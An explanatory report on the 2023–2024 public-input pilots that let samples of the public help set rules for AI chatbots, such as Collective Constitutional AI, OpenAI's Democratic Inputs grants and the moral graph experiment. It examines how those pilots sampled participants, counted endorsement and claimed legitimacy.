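# How the 2023–2024 AI public-input pilots measured legitimacy

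## The pilots and the meanings of legitimacy

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, first learn to write from a huge body of text. A second stage of training then shapes how they behave, including which requests they refuse, whether they take sides on disputed questions and how they answer somebody in distress. The companies that build the models decide what this second stage should aim for. In 2023, several projects tried handing part of that decision to members of the public. Their organizers published the results between October 2023 and June 2024, along with figures on how many participants approved of them, how far opposed groups agreed on them and whether people thought the process was fair.

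Most of those figures come from three sources. Collective Constitutional AI was a joint project of Anthropic, which makes Claude, and the Collective Intelligence Project (CIP), a San Francisco organisation that works on public input into AI. Democratic Inputs to AI was a grant programme in which OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, funded ten outside teams. The Meaning Alignment Institute, a research group, ran the moral graph experiment with one of those ten grants.

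### Rules by popular vote

Anthropic already had a way to train a model on written rules, which it calls Constitutional AI. The more common method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, pays workers to compare pairs of answers from a model and then trains the model towards the sort of answer they prefer. In Constitutional AI, people still make the comparisons for helpfulness, but a model makes others using a constitution, a list of principles written by the developer that mostly take the form "Choose the response that is more X". A model produces two responses to each prompt in a database, and a grader model picks the one that fits a principle better. Those picks train a preference model, which scores responses, and its scores serve as the reward in training the final model. The principles influence the chatbot through this training, and it does not look anything up in the constitution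 while it talks to a user.

Anthropic's staff wrote the constitution behind Claude, borrowing from documents such as the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. This gave developers an "outsized role" in choosing the model's values, according to *Collective Constitutional AI*, Anthropic's October 2023 post about the pilot. So the two organisations kept the training method but changed who wrote the rules. A survey company recruited 1,002 US adults who had some familiarity with generative AI. They saw the request "Help us pick rules for our AI Chatbot!" on a web page.

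They did this on Polis, an open-source platform that governments and news organisations have used to find out what large groups think. Participants read short statements, vote agree, disagree or pass on each, and can submit statements for others to vote on. Software chooses which statements to show each participant, so hardly anyone sees them all. The votes form a table with a row for each participant and a column for each statement. Polis uses principal components analysis, a standard technique for finding the main dimensions along which data vary, to place each participant on a two-dimensional map. A clustering algorithm then divides the map into opinion groups. Each group is a set of people who voted alike, and it need not match a party, an age group or any other label its members would use for themselves. In this pilot the algorithm found two groups. The participants did not argue with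 one another, and *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth et al., 2024), the full paper on the pilot, names deliberation between participants as a possible addition to a later version.

The team changed the usual Polis rules in one respect: each person had to cast 30 votes before adding a statement, which cut down on duplicates and nonsense. To show what a usable statement looked like, the researchers supplied 21 of their own, seven of them inspired by Anthropic's existing constitution. The public contributed 1,127 statements and 38,252 votes. (Huang and colleagues give the average as 34 votes per person. Dividing by 1,002 participants gives 38; 34 is the number of votes per statement.)

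CIP, which handled moderation alone, removed most of the statements because they were duplicates, nonsense, hateful or demands that a list of principles could not meet. This left 275. The researchers ranked these by group-aware consensus, a score that is high only when every opinion group tends to agree with a statement, and worked down the list until they had 95 distinct ideas, the number they had counted in Anthropic's constitution. They merged near-repeats and reworded the remaining statements as instructions, so that "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful". Anthropic then trained two models that differed only in their constitutions, the Public model on this new one and the Standard model on the company's own.

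### Ten grants from OpenAI

OpenAI paid outside teams to design the process. *Democratic inputs to AI* (2023), the call for applications that its non-profit arm issued on 25 May, offered ten teams $100,000 each. Each team had to involve at least 500 participants, publish a report by 20 October and release its code under an open-source licence. Teams could choose from a list of questions about model behaviour, such as when an assistant may give medical or legal advice and how it should describe the views of public figures.

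The call defined a democratic process as one in which a broadly representative group of people exchange opinions, deliberate and decide by a transparent method. OpenAI added that it did not intend the results to be binding, at least for the time being, and that it cared more about progress on the process than about the answers. It left measurement to the applicants, encouraging them to set up metrics of quality, such as participant satisfaction and shifts in polarization, and to invent new ones. This partly explains why the teams' figures are hard to compare.

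According to OpenAI's account of the results, *Democratic inputs to AI grant program* (2024), nearly 1,000 applications arrived from 113 countries, and a committee of OpenAI staff and outside experts in democratic governance picked the ten teams. Collective Dialogues, Energize.AI, and Recursive Public looked for policies that polarized groups would all support. Recursive Public adapted its method from the Taiwanese civic project vTaiwan. The Meaning Alignment Institute entered Democratic Fine-Tuning. The Case Law team set out to build a collection of example cases, with judgments on them, that could serve as precedents. Generative Social Choice used a language model and voting theory to reduce free-text opinions to a short slate with a mathematical guarantee of fair representation, while Inclusive.AI compared voting methods, including one that gave people tokens to spread across statements.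 Deliberation at Scale put participants into small video calls with an AI facilitator. Rappler, a Philippine news organisation, ran focus groups online and in person, and Ubuntu-AI built a platform that pays African creatives for contributing to machine learning about their work.

The teams that published measurements matter most for this comparison. After their grants, Collective Dialogues and Democratic Fine-Tuning both published full papers that report their measurements in detail.

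*Democratic Policy Development using Collective Dialogues and AI* (Konya, Schirch and colleagues, 2023) describes a process that the team ran three times with the US public, on medical advice, vaccine information, and wars and conflicts. Each run took two weeks, cost around $10,000 and involved more than 1,500 people. The process begins with 200 to 300 of them in an online session on Remesh, a platform made by Konya's employer. They read background material, answer open questions in their own words and vote on one another's answers. Each person can vote on only a small fraction of the hundreds of answers, so software estimates the missing votes from the ones people cast.

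The team then selects the answers with the best support across demographic groups. GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, summarises them and drafts policy clauses, and the facilitators choose which drafts go into a first version. Subject experts suggest revisions. Participants in a second public session comment on the revised text and give reasons for and against it, after which the team edits it again. Finally, a third, larger group votes on each clause and on the whole, and GPT-4 checks for conflicts with the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. The result is a concise set of policy guidelines for AI assistants.

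### Values cards and the moral graph

The Meaning Alignment Institute's team thought that votes on statements failed to capture people's values. In *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024) list statements from the Anthropic pilot, including "The AI should be fun" and "The AI should always do the right thing", and ask whether two people who agree with one of these share any particular value. Following the philosopher Charles Taylor, they use "value" narrowly to mean a criterion that someone uses in making a choice and that is not merely a means to an end. For example, a person picking a restaurant for a reunion with a dear friend wants it to be open and to allow some intimacy, but only the wish for intimacy counts as a value.

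To elicit such values, the experiment had each of 500 Americans choose one of three awkward requests to a chatbot: a Christian girl considering an abortion asks what to do, a parent asks how to handle a ten-year-old who refuses to do homework, or a user asks what weapons the January 6 rioters carried. Participants then told a GPT-4 interviewer what the chatbot should consider in replying. They tended to answer with a rule or a slogan, so the interviewer asked what they would pay attention to in such a choice, when they had lived by the value themselves, or whom they admired for living by it. GPT-4 used the answers to draft a values card with a title, a short summary and a list of things to attend to, which the participant could edit until satisfied. For someone who might have said "pro-choice", the list could include ways to encourage the girl to make her own choice without imposing any other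 agenda. Software then merged cards that expressed the same value in different words.

The arrows come from a separate task, in which participants read three short stories written by GPT-4. Each story is based on two related cards and describes someone who used to act on one value and now acts on the other, in a stated context such as advising a person in distress. Participants say whether the character became wiser, answering yes, no or not sure. If a majority say yes, an arrow runs from the old value to the new one. Value *a* is defined as wiser than value *b* in context *c* if someone who has learned to choose by *a* no longer needs to choose by *b* in *c*, because *a* makes clear what was important about *b* or balances it with other values. The cards and arrows together make up the moral graph, and the whole procedure is called moral graph elicitation.

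To find the leading values in a context, the team applied PageRank, an algorithm that passes support along a chain of arrows. An arrow from B to A counts in favour of A. If another arrow runs from A to D, some of B's support passes on to D, including support from people who never compared B with D. This is much less direct than a vote on Polis. GPT-4 also writes the stories, under instructions to make each change look like a plausible gain in wisdom, and Klingefjord and colleagues concede that they do not know how far a convincing story can sway people. The finished graph had 85 values and 100 arrows. The team left training a model to later work.

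The three projects overlap in people and partners. OpenAI supported the moral graph experiment, and Ryan Lowe was a researcher at OpenAI for most of the work. Lowe and his two co-authors also re-ran the Anthropic pilot's Polis process as a point of comparison, so one team ran both of the processes being compared. CIP, Anthropic's partner, was also a partner of OpenAI at the time. In its call for applications, OpenAI thanked Saffron Huang and Divya Siddarth of CIP, Lowe, and Aviv Ovadya, a co-author of the Collective Dialogues paper. These connections don't discredit any particular reported figure, but they make similar results from the three projects weaker confirmation than similar results from unconnected groups would be.

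### Legitimacy as a standard and as a belief

Legitimacy is the quality that gives people reason to accept a rule or decision because of how it came about or what it achieves, even when they disagree with it. Disagreement matters here because someone who likes a rule already has a reason to accept it. The political scientist Fritz Scharpf (1998) sets a stricter standard for governments in *Interdependence and Democratic Legitimation*, where a legitimating argument has to establish a moral duty to obey binding decisions "even if they conflict with individual preferences".

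Scharpf finds two kinds of argument in Lincoln's phrase about government by the people and for the people. Input legitimacy comes from consulting the right people and counting their input properly, so that laws deserve obedience because, in some sense, those who live under them made them. Output legitimacy comes from results that are good and fair to the groups concerned. Klingefjord and colleagues also include the condition that results be open to checking. The two kinds of legitimacy do not always go together. A rule that everyone consents to has strong input legitimacy, but where preferences conflict, the search for consensus may block any effective solution. Majority voting gets more done, but the losers have reason to accept the result only if the winners give some weight to the losers' welfare, so democracies add courts and guaranteed rights.

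The Anthropic pilot and Collective Dialogues both select for agreement across groups, so they fall on the consensual side of this divide and are open to its weakness, which is that vague wording tends to win agreement. As an example, Klingefjord and colleagues quote a principle from the public constitution, "Choose the response that has the most good qualities".

*Democracy and Legitimacy in the European Union Revisited* (Schmidt, 2010) adds throughput legitimacy, which concerns what happens between input and output. It depends on whether the people running a process work efficiently, answer for what they do, let citizens see it and stay open to outside groups. A great deal happened at this stage in all three projects. CIP decided which statements were irrelevant, facilitators chose among GPT-4's clauses, and a prompt shaped the stories about wisdom. Even a perfect sample or a popular result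 would not show that these steps were done well. Anthropic addressed the problem by publishing a list of its judgment calls, which lets outsiders inspect them but does not show whether a different team would have arrived at a similar constitution.

The discussion so far concerns whether a process meets a standard. Perceived legitimacy is whether people say they regard a process as legitimate. A survey can measure this, but judging whether a process meets a standard requires an argument about what the standard should be. Scharpf makes this distinction when discussing economic interdependence, which many observers interpret as a loss of democratic legitimacy at the normative level and which may produce dissatisfaction with governments at the empirical level. A process can meet the standard without being perceived as legitimate, and the reverse is also possible. People can resent a fair process,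 or be content with one that left out half of those it affects if nobody told them about the omission.

The pilots drew on different ideas of legitimacy. Huang and colleagues appeal to the philosopher Iason Gabriel, who argues that the aim should be to find principles that people widely hold to be fair, rather than the one true moral theory, and to do so through a procedure that gives no party an arbitrary advantage. They argue that they approached this because every participant had an equal ability to express views and vote. This argument covers only the people already in the process, not how they were chosen or the editing afterwards. Elsewhere they give a different reason for confidence, which is that low polarization reduces the risk that some subgroup will reject the principles, and they call broad consensus "crucial for the legitimacy" of any such effort. A low risk of rejection is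 closer to a forecast of how people will react than to a feature of the procedure, such as equal voice.

Klingefjord and colleagues list legitimacy as one of six criteria for a set of values used to guide a model's training; the values should also be fine-grained, generalizable, scalable, robust and auditable. They adopt the terms input and output legitimacy, citing Scharpf, but redefine the first. On their definition, a process has input legitimacy if participants believe that the input came from an appropriate group and that the organisers counted it appropriately. Scharpf requires decisions to originate in the authentic preferences of the people concerned, whether or not participants believe that they do. Input legitimacy is far easier to measure on the new definition, because a questionnaire is enough, but a high score is evidence of perceived legitimacy and does not show whether the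 process meets Scharpf's requirement. The Meaning Alignment Institute's earlier *Introducing Democratic Fine-Tuning* set a more demanding standard. It argued that millions of people would accept a democratically fine-tuned model only if all of them had a part in shaping it, which a sample of 500 cannot test.

Konya and colleagues aim for policy that reflects "informed public will". They judge a policy by its representativeness (how well it reflects informed public consensus) and its quality (whether it is clear and reflects expert knowledge). Their support figures relate to representativeness, and they left objective measures of quality for future work.

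Scharpf's vocabulary is difficult to apply here because the duty to obey concerns binding decisions, and OpenAI had said in advance that it did not intend its grantees' results to bind anyone yet. Participants in those experiments did not have to live under outcomes they disliked. They were rating an exercise, and may have rated it more favorably than they would rate rules they had to follow.

| Pilot | Published | Sponsor | Participants | Product |
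|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collective Constitutional AI | October 2023 (post); June 2024 (paper) | Anthropic and CIP | 1,002 US adults | A public constitution and a model trained on it |
| Collective Dialogues | November 2023 | OpenAI grant | More than 1,500 in each of three US runs | Three sets of policy guidelines |
| Moral graph experiment (Democratic Fine-Tuning) | April 2024 (paper) | OpenAI grant | 500 Americans | A moral graph of 85 values and 100 arrows |
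| The other eight grant teams | January 2024 (OpenAI's summary) | OpenAI grants | At least 500 each, under the call's terms | Prototypes, code and reports |

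## Who was asked, and how well the samples covered the public

Input legitimacy first requires organisers to consult the right people. All three main pilots tried to do this by paying members of online survey panels, chosen so that the group resembled the American public on a few traits. Their papers describe the samples as representative, which is fair for the matched traits, but how well the samples represent the public in other ways depends on who joins survey panels.

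### Filling quotas from a paid panel

A survey panel is a pool of people who have signed up to answer questionnaires or do other online tasks for money. When they join, they fill in a profile with facts such as age and sex. Researchers who want a sample that looks like the country set a quota for each group based on its national share. If a fifth of adults are 65 or over, a sample of 1,000 needs 200 people of that age. The panel company offers the study to its members, who take it up in whatever order they see it, and closes each group once its quota is full. In a census-balanced sample, the national shares come from the census.

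Quotas control how many older people take part, but not which ones. Those who do are panel members who saw the study and thought the fee worth their time (Konya and colleagues paid $12 to $15 an hour). The sample's average answer to a question, such as whether a chatbot should give medical advice, is the average of each group's answers weighted by that group's share of the sample. Quotas correct the shares, but the group averages will still be wrong if 70-year-olds who do online surveys for money think differently about chatbots from 70-year-olds who don't, which seems quite likely.

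Pew Research Center's *A majority of Americans have heard of ChatGPT* (2023) uses a panel recruited by random selection. Pew, a US polling organisation, picks residential addresses at random and invites people who live there, so nearly every adult has some chance of selection. It then weights the answers by gender, race, party, education and other traits. Commercial panels also collect answers online, but their members sign themselves up.

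Later studies give an idea of who takes part in research on Prolific, the panel that two of the three pilots used. The 1,725 participants in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025) were English-speaking US residents with a good record on at least 100 earlier Prolific tasks. Democrats made up 49% of them and Republicans 20%. At least a bachelor's degree was held by 58%, compared with a little over a third of American adults, and only 4.5% were Hispanic or Latino. The Prolific sample in *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks* (2026) was well spread by age and nearly even by sex, but 93% of its members used generative AI and more than a quarter reported a background in technology. A party quota would have fixed the shortage of Republicans in the 2025 sample, but it would not have required a smaller share of graduates.

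A larger sample doesn't solve this. If researchers select people at random, 500 respondents give a margin of error of about 4.4 percentage points and 1,000 give about 3.1. Those margins cover only the chance variation in who gets selected. If the panel's views differ from the public's, a larger sample from it only gives a more precise estimate of what panel members think.

### The three main samples, trait by trait

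| | Collective Constitutional AI | Moral graph experiment | Collective Dialogues |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 1,002 | 500 | Over 1,500 per run: 200–300 in the opening session, 1,000 in the final vote, the rest in between |
| Panel | PureSpectrum | Prolific | Prolific |
| Age | Matched | Matched | Results reported by group |
| Gender or sex | Matched | Matched | Results reported by group |
| Income | Matched | Not matched | – |
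| Geography | Matched | Not matched | – |
| Race | Unavailable from the panel company | Not matched | Results reported by group |
| Political party | Not matched | Matched | Results reported by group |
| Education | Not matched | Not matched | Results reported by group |
| Religion | Not matched | Not matched | Results reported by group |
| Familiarity with AI | Required | No requirement reported | Background material for everyone |

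The last column of the table marks the traits by which Konya and colleagues broke down support for the finished policies. A breakdown by party shows how the Republicans in the sample voted, but not whether the sample had the right number of Republicans or whether they were representative of Republicans generally. Konya and colleagues describe their sampling as census-balanced, but the US census doesn't collect data on party or religion, so balancing to it could not have ensured that the sample matched the public on either.

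The total of 1,500 also combines people who did different tasks. The first draft of each policy was based on the views of the 200 to 300 people in the opening session. A random sample of that size would have had a margin of error of around 6 or 7 points. About 90% of the recruits for each session finished it. If the others gave up because they found the platform hard to use, those who finished were more comfortable with technology than the balanced group the team had recruited.

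In Collective Constitutional AI, Huang and colleagues relied on the demographic tools of PureSpectrum, a survey company, which did not let them include race. They also chose not to break down the votes by demographic group, citing privacy and a wish to avoid suggesting that participants spoke for particular groups. As a result, the paper cannot show whether, say, older or poorer participants disagreed with the principles that went into the constitution. The researchers say they try to avoid strong claims that the input represents the will of the US public as a whole, but elsewhere in the paper they describe the principles as chosen by a representative sample of the American public.

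Of the three, only the moral graph experiment is known to have matched its sample on party. This made sense for a study that asked about abortion and the January 6 riot, and the party imbalance in the 2025 Prolific sample suggests that the quota corrected a real skew. Klingefjord and colleagues also recruited two samples of 300, equivalent to their main one, for their re-runs of the Polis process. Using similar people for both processes makes the comparison fairer, but it also means that the re-runs did not repeat the Anthropic pilot with the same sort of participants. The original pilot had three times as many people, from another panel, matched on income and geography instead of party, and all of them had passed a test of familiarity with AI.

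Two other grant teams reported on their participants in ways that don't fit the table. Energize.AI tested its platform, Aligned, with 680 people. The abstract of *Aligned* (Shaotran, Pesok and colleagues, 2023) describes these as "initial tests" and names no population that the 680 were supposed to represent, so the number shows only that the platform could handle several hundred users. The Inclusive.AI team deliberately recruited people from groups that would make up only a small part of a national sample.

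### What the familiarity screen removed

Huang and colleagues invited only people who said they had recently discussed generative AI and read news about it. This was a stricter filter than the one described in the body of their paper, which says they excluded people with no familiarity with generative AI. The appendix gives the two screening questions. The first asked what topics people had discussed with friends or family in the last month, and offered the economy, generative AI or ChatGPT, TikTok, the 2024 elections, or none of these. The second asked what news articles they had read in the last four months, and also listed generative AI or ChatGPT among the options. People had to choose it both times, so the filter would have excluded someone who used ChatGPT every day at work but hadn't discussed it with friends or family.

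The team used the filter because pilot runs without it had produced bad data, including more submissions that looked like spam, and other attempts to educate participants about the topic had not fixed the problem. The team noted that 58% of Americans had heard of or used ChatGPT in March 2023 and assumed that the filter "would not overly bias the resulting sample".

The 58% is the share of adults in Pew's survey who had heard of ChatGPT. Of all adults, 18% had heard a lot about it and 39% a little (the two don't quite add up because of rounding). Only 14% had used it. So even a filter that only required people to have heard of ChatGPT would have removed 42% of adults, and it would have removed some groups more than others. Awareness was 78% among Asian adults, around 60% among White adults and roughly half among Black and Hispanic adults. It was also higher among men, people under 30 and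 people in richer households.

Awareness varied most by education among the groups for which Pew gave figures. The table below applies Pew's awareness rates to a rough split of American adults by education, to show how the educational mix would change if a sample included only people who were aware.

| Education | Approximate share of adults | Had heard of ChatGPT | Share of those who pass |
|---|---|---|---|
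| High school or less | 38% | 41% | 27% |
| Some college | 27% | 59% | 28% |
| Bachelor's degree | 22% | 71% | 27% |
| Postgraduate degree | 13% | 79% | 18% |

The share of people with a degree rises from 35% of the public to 45% of the sample. The income quota would have reduced this gap somewhat, because income and education are correlated, but the pilot had no quota for education or race. The quotas it did have could not undo the filter's effect. If the filter excludes an older woman who has never heard of ChatGPT, her place goes to an older woman who has discussed it with her family. The sample then has the right mix of ages and genders but still leaves out people who have never heard of ChatGPT.

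The actual filter must have been stricter than this. Pew didn't ask about conversations or news reading, but people who had recently done both were probably more like the 18% who had heard a lot about ChatGPT than the full 58% who had heard of it. Postgraduates were about 1.4 times as likely as the average adult to have heard of ChatGPT and about 1.8 times as likely to have heard a lot about it, so a stricter filter would skew the sample further toward them. More people had probably heard of ChatGPT by the time the pilot ran, which would reduce the skew.

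The error that the filter introduces depends on the share of the public it excludes and how differently those people would have answered. Let *p* be the share of the public that passes the filter, *A* the share of those people who agree with a statement, and *B* the share of everybody else who would agree. Agreement across the whole public is *pA* + (1 − *p*)*B*, but the filtered sample measures only *A*, so the error is (1 − *p*)(*A* − *B*). Suppose 80% of the people who pass agree and 60% of the others would. The sample then overstates public agreement by about 8 points if *p* is 58%, and by about 16 points if *p* is 18%.

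The argument concerns only *p*. The error also depends on how much people who pass the filter disagree with people who fail it, and it can be large even when most people pass. The main run could not measure that disagreement because nobody who failed the filter got to vote. The assumption that the filter would not overly bias the sample may be true, but the 58% figure is weak support for it.

A better defence is that the team used the votes to rank statements. If people who had never come across a chatbot would have been less keen on every statement by about the same amount, including them would hardly have changed the ranking. But the constitution could have been different if the gap varied between statements. These people might, for example, care more than others about plain language, or about the machine saying clearly that it is a machine. They also had no chance to write statements of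 their own, and reweighting the votes cannot recover ideas that nobody submitted.

Other researchers have kept such people in their samples. *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (2026) reports a May 2025 survey of 1,503 US residents, 163 of whom were not at all familiar with generative AI or had first heard of it during the survey. The researchers skipped some questions for them, including those about their use of AI, but still asked what they thought of AI in general. A similar approach might have worked on Polis, where voting and writing are separate activities. The appendix describes the problem as spammy submissions, so the team could have let everyone vote and restricted who could submit.

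Konya and colleagues relied instead on the background material that opened each session. This approach has its own drawbacks. The facilitators decide what people learn, everyone gets the same material regardless of what they already know, and the method suits only issues the public can grasp quickly. Huang and colleagues themselves recommend a larger educational component for communities that have had little contact with generative AI.

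### Optimists online

Recruiting online may skew a sample's attitudes even without a filter. OpenAI reported that some of its grant teams found that their online recruits "leaned more optimistic toward AI", which went along with greater support and enthusiasm for AI models' behaviour in general. OpenAI did not say which teams found this or how strongly the recruits leaned that way.

The finding matters most for approval ratings, since people who already like AI assistants are likely to favor a policy for them. In a hypothetical case, 85% of optimists and 65% of everyone else support a policy. If optimists are half of the public but 70% of the panel, the survey reports 79% support when the true figure is 75%. An overestimate of this size could make a narrow minority look like a majority, but it would not explain a large majority.

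OpenAI did not report that online recruits wanted looser rules. People who are enthusiastic about how models behave could still want them to be strict about medical advice, and might even be enthusiastic because they think the models already are.

Teams could have checked for the lean by asking recruits how they felt about AI before the session and comparing the answers with a random-sample survey. Pew had already run one in 2021 and found that Americans were more likely to express concern than excitement about the growing use of AI in daily life. Teams could also have used the comparison to reweight votes, although the concerned people on a panel may not be typical of concerned people elsewhere.

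### People whom panels miss

Most of the grant teams had serious difficulty recruiting people without good internet access. OpenAI attributed this to the recruitment platforms, most of which could not reach such people or were not available where they lived. Konya and colleagues accept that their process works only for publics that are generally online and comfortable with technology. To reach more people, they suggest in-person help, voice calls and the messaging apps people already use.

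Even a perfect national sample would include few people from small groups. A group that makes up 1% of adults would supply about ten of the 1,002 participants in the Anthropic pilot. A general sample can include people with a common experience by chance. Klingefjord and colleagues, for example, searched their interviews and found 60 in which the participant mentioned having had or considered an abortion. To include people in rarer circumstances, a team has to recruit them specifically.

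In *Inclusive.AI*, Sharma, Kwon and colleagues recruited people with disabilities and people from the Global South (the poorer regions of Africa, Asia and Latin America) for their online voting experiments. They argue that people with disabilities are often among the first to adopt AI tools and among those most at risk of harm from them. Their example is Be My Eyes, an app that connects blind people with sighted volunteers. The app introduced an AI service that described pictures, and blind users protested when it would not describe images showing human faces and bodies.

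The Anthropic pilot's general sample also addressed such interests, but only broadly. Participants submitted three statements asking for AI to be accessible to people with disabilities, and the team merged these into a principle of the public constitution. The principle is only to give the most accessible and understanding response, which doesn't settle whether an app should describe a stranger's face to a blind user who wants the description when the stranger might not. Sharma and colleagues' results carry weight because the respondents depend on the app and know what is at stake in that choice, but the results can't stand in for the views of a national public.

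Rappler's team held more than a dozen consultations between September and November 2023, with participants from across the Philippines and from various sectors. Human moderators led some of the discussions, and ChatGPT led others in a chat room, playing a moderator called Rai. The team transcribed the human-led discussions with Whisper, OpenAI's speech-recognition tool. Rappler reported that some of Whisper's errors significantly changed the meaning of what participants had said in Tagalog, Binisaya and Hiligaynon, three major Philippine languages. The transcripts therefore did not reliably capture the views of participants who spoke these languages.

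A count of participants cannot reveal this failure, because organisers will still list someone as consulted if the transcript gives the wrong opinion. The errors fell on speakers of languages that the software handled badly, and Rappler could spot them because it had people who knew those languages. The same risk applies to any pilot that uses software to process what participants say, including one that has a language model summarise typed answers.

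The Ubuntu-AI team tried to give people a direct reason to take part by paying African creatives for material about their own designs. Prolific members also get paid, but for time spent answering other people's questions. Ubuntu-AI pays for material that its participants made and understand better than the developers do, which might attract people who would never join a survey panel. But supplying designs is different from deciding on rules, so a long list of contributors would show that the platform had reached people in Africa, but not what they thought a model should be allowed to do.

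### A global sample with a disclaimer

The Collective Intelligence Project later ran Global Dialogues, a series of surveys in which people around the world answer questions about AI and vote on one another's ideas. Round 9, which asked about AI in democratic decisions, had 1,103 participants in 69 countries. This sample was far broader geographically than any of the American ones, but it averaged only 16 people per country.

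In its report on the round, CIP says the survey is "not a nationally representative opinion poll" and was meant to give an overview of regional patterns, without statistical precision for any single country. The participants came from Prolific and needed reliable internet access. They were mostly urban and digitally engaged, and 67% were under 35, although most of the world's adults are older than that. CIP also publishes a Global Representativeness Index score for every round to track how representative the participants are.

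This is a clear improvement on calling a sample representative and naming three or four traits. A reader who learns that two-thirds of the participants were under 35 can guess which results to distrust, and a published score lets outsiders see whether coverage improves from one round to the next. But neither the age figure nor the score adds the people who were missing from the sample. The disclaimer also comes at the end of the report, after several pages about what "the global public" and "people" want. Those pages give percentages to one decimal place, though with about 1,000 answers to a question, even a random sample of the world would have a margin of error of 3 percentage points.

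## Endorsement rates and what people were endorsing

An endorsement rate is the share of respondents who approve a statement, a clause or a whole result. Collective Dialogues reported rates of 75% to 81% for its three policies, and Energize.AI reported 93% for the guidelines produced on its Aligned platform. Collective Constitutional AI collected votes on hundreds of statements but published no rate for the constitution as a whole. Ranking the pilots by these rates would be a mistake because participants were judging different things at different stages, and in one case software supplied most of the votes.

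| Figure | People asked | What they judged | Stage | Observed or estimated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collective Dialogues, 75%, 81% and 78% | About 1,000 per policy | The whole policy | After all revisions | Observed |
| Collective Dialogues, 63–95% | The same people | Single clauses | After all revisions | Observed |
| Collective Dialogues, support for written answers | 200–300 per policy | One another's answers | Before drafting | Mostly estimated |
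| Collective Constitutional AI, 38,252 votes | 1,002 | Single statements, about a seventh of them each | Before selection and editing | Observed, but sparse |
| Aligned, 93% | 680 | 30 guidelines | Not stated in the abstract | Not stated in the abstract |

### How Collective Dialogues wrote a policy

Each Collective Dialogues run opens with background reading, after which participants deliberate only in writing. They answer a moderator's open questions, vote on other people's answers, and choose between pairs of answers. In a live session, each person then sees what share of the group agrees with their own answer, along with a varied selection of other answers. In the early questions, people compare experiences and weigh trade-offs. The later questions are about what the policy should be, and only the answers to these go into the draft.

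GPT-4 summarises the best-supported answers to each of these later questions, then follows a second prompt to turn the summary into clauses, using two well-written clauses as examples. It also helps find the answer that best backs each clause, and rates from 0 to 1 how strongly that answer implies the clause. The software multiplies this rating by the answer's level of support to get a justification score.

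In an example Konya and colleagues give from the vaccine run, GPT-4 wrote a clause telling the assistant to provide links to reputable medical sources and peer-reviewed studies. The answer it was based on had a rating of 0.8 and support of 0.6, so the clause scored 0.48. But that answer concerned only users who clearly meant to use the information to make a health decision, and it didn't mention links. The clause went further than anything participants had voted for. GPT-4 typically generated 30 to 40 clauses, and the facilitators picked 7 to 15 of them for the first version of the policy.

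The facilitators next consulted experts, whom they recruited through their personal networks. The draft policy on medical advice had the assistant rely on "trusted sources" without defining them. Doctors pointed out that medicine has a rough hierarchy of evidence, so the team added a clause that ranks sources, with the guidelines of medical societies at the top and doctors' opinions at the bottom. This probably improved the policy, but the ranking was the doctors' idea rather than the public's.

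In the second public session, participants rated each section of the revised policy so the facilitators could change the text to address opponents' objections. The facilitators also collected the most widely shared arguments for and against the policy into a short statement for the final voters to read.

By this point GPT-4, the experts and the facilitators had all altered the text, so the votes from the opening session could no longer show whether the public supported it.

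### Filling in the missing votes

Most of the votes behind the first draft were predictions. Each run collected around 5,000 written answers and nearly 100,000 votes, or about 20 votes per answer. If opinion on an answer were evenly split, 20 randomly chosen voters would give a margin of error of about 22 percentage points. That is too few votes to reliably identify the best-supported answers, let alone how each demographic group felt about them.

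Remesh gets around this with a technique called elicitation inference. The votes form a table like the one on Polis, with most cells empty. A latent factor model gives each participant and each answer a short list of numbers, all the same length, and predicts a vote by multiplying the two lists item by item and adding the results. It adjusts the numbers until the predictions match the known votes as closely as possible, then fills in the blanks. Someone who keeps voting for cautious answers ends up with numbers that predict a yes to other cautious answers. Remesh combines this model with a language model, which can also use the wording of the answers, and then calculates support from the completed table as if everyone had voted on every answer.

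This is a sensible way to decide which of several hundred answers deserve attention, but it works less well for people with unusual combinations of views. For example, a nurse might be wary of AI in general but think an assistant should give exact drug doses. The model may predict that she would vote against an answer supporting this, because the people she usually votes with did. The completed table would then count her as an opponent of something she supports. Konya and colleagues don't report how often the predictions were right in these runs, so it is hard to know how much such errors mattered.

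The headline support figures don't have this problem, because a finished policy was short enough for every participant in the last session to vote on each clause and on the policy as a whole.

### The final vote

For each policy, the team recruited a new sample of about 1,000 people. Participants learned about the issue and how the policy had come about, read the final text with the arguments for and against it, and then voted. The policy on medical advice got 75% support, the one on wars and conflicts got 81%, and the one on vaccine information got 78%. Support for individual clauses ranged from 63% to 95%.

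A vote by a new sample is much better evidence than a vote by the people who had helped with the draft. They might have approved the policy partly because they recognised their own ideas in it. The team had also chosen answers because they did well in the opening session, and some would have done well by luck, because that sample happened to like them or the software overestimated their support. A new sample is unlikely to repeat the same accidents. It also judges the actual wording, including whatever the experts and GPT-4 had added. Konya and colleagues don't mention barring people who had taken part in earlier sessions, but Prolific's panel is so large that there was probably little overlap.

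The team also asked the final voters whether they supported the policy before and after they rated its clauses. Support rose every time. Konya and colleagues take this as basic evidence of deliberation, since people who deliberate tend to update their views. That could be right, because rating each clause makes people read the policy properly, and some may have found it more reasonable than they first assumed.

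But people also like to be consistent. Someone who has just approved nine clauses out of ten may feel awkward about rejecting the policy that contains them, even if they have learned nothing new. Both explanations predict the same rise, so the before-and-after comparison can't separate them. The team could have asked a random half of the sample to read the clauses carefully without rating them. If support had risen just as much in that half, careful reading would be the better explanation. This problem also affects the headline figures of 75%, 81% and 78%. The session plan put the overall vote after the clause votes, so these figures seem to be the higher of the two measurements.

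Recruiting online may have pushed the figures up further. Konya and colleagues' participants were more excited about AI than people in a comparable Pew survey, and the more excited they were, the more likely they were to support the policy. The team estimated that, in the worst case, true support for the medical advice policy could be as much as 10% lower than measured. The estimate assumes that Pew's figures were accurate and still up to date, and that excitement about AI was the only imbalance that needed correcting. But the samples also had too many White and non-religious people and too few Hispanic people and Protestants. Even if true support for the medical policy was 65%, it would still be a clear majority.

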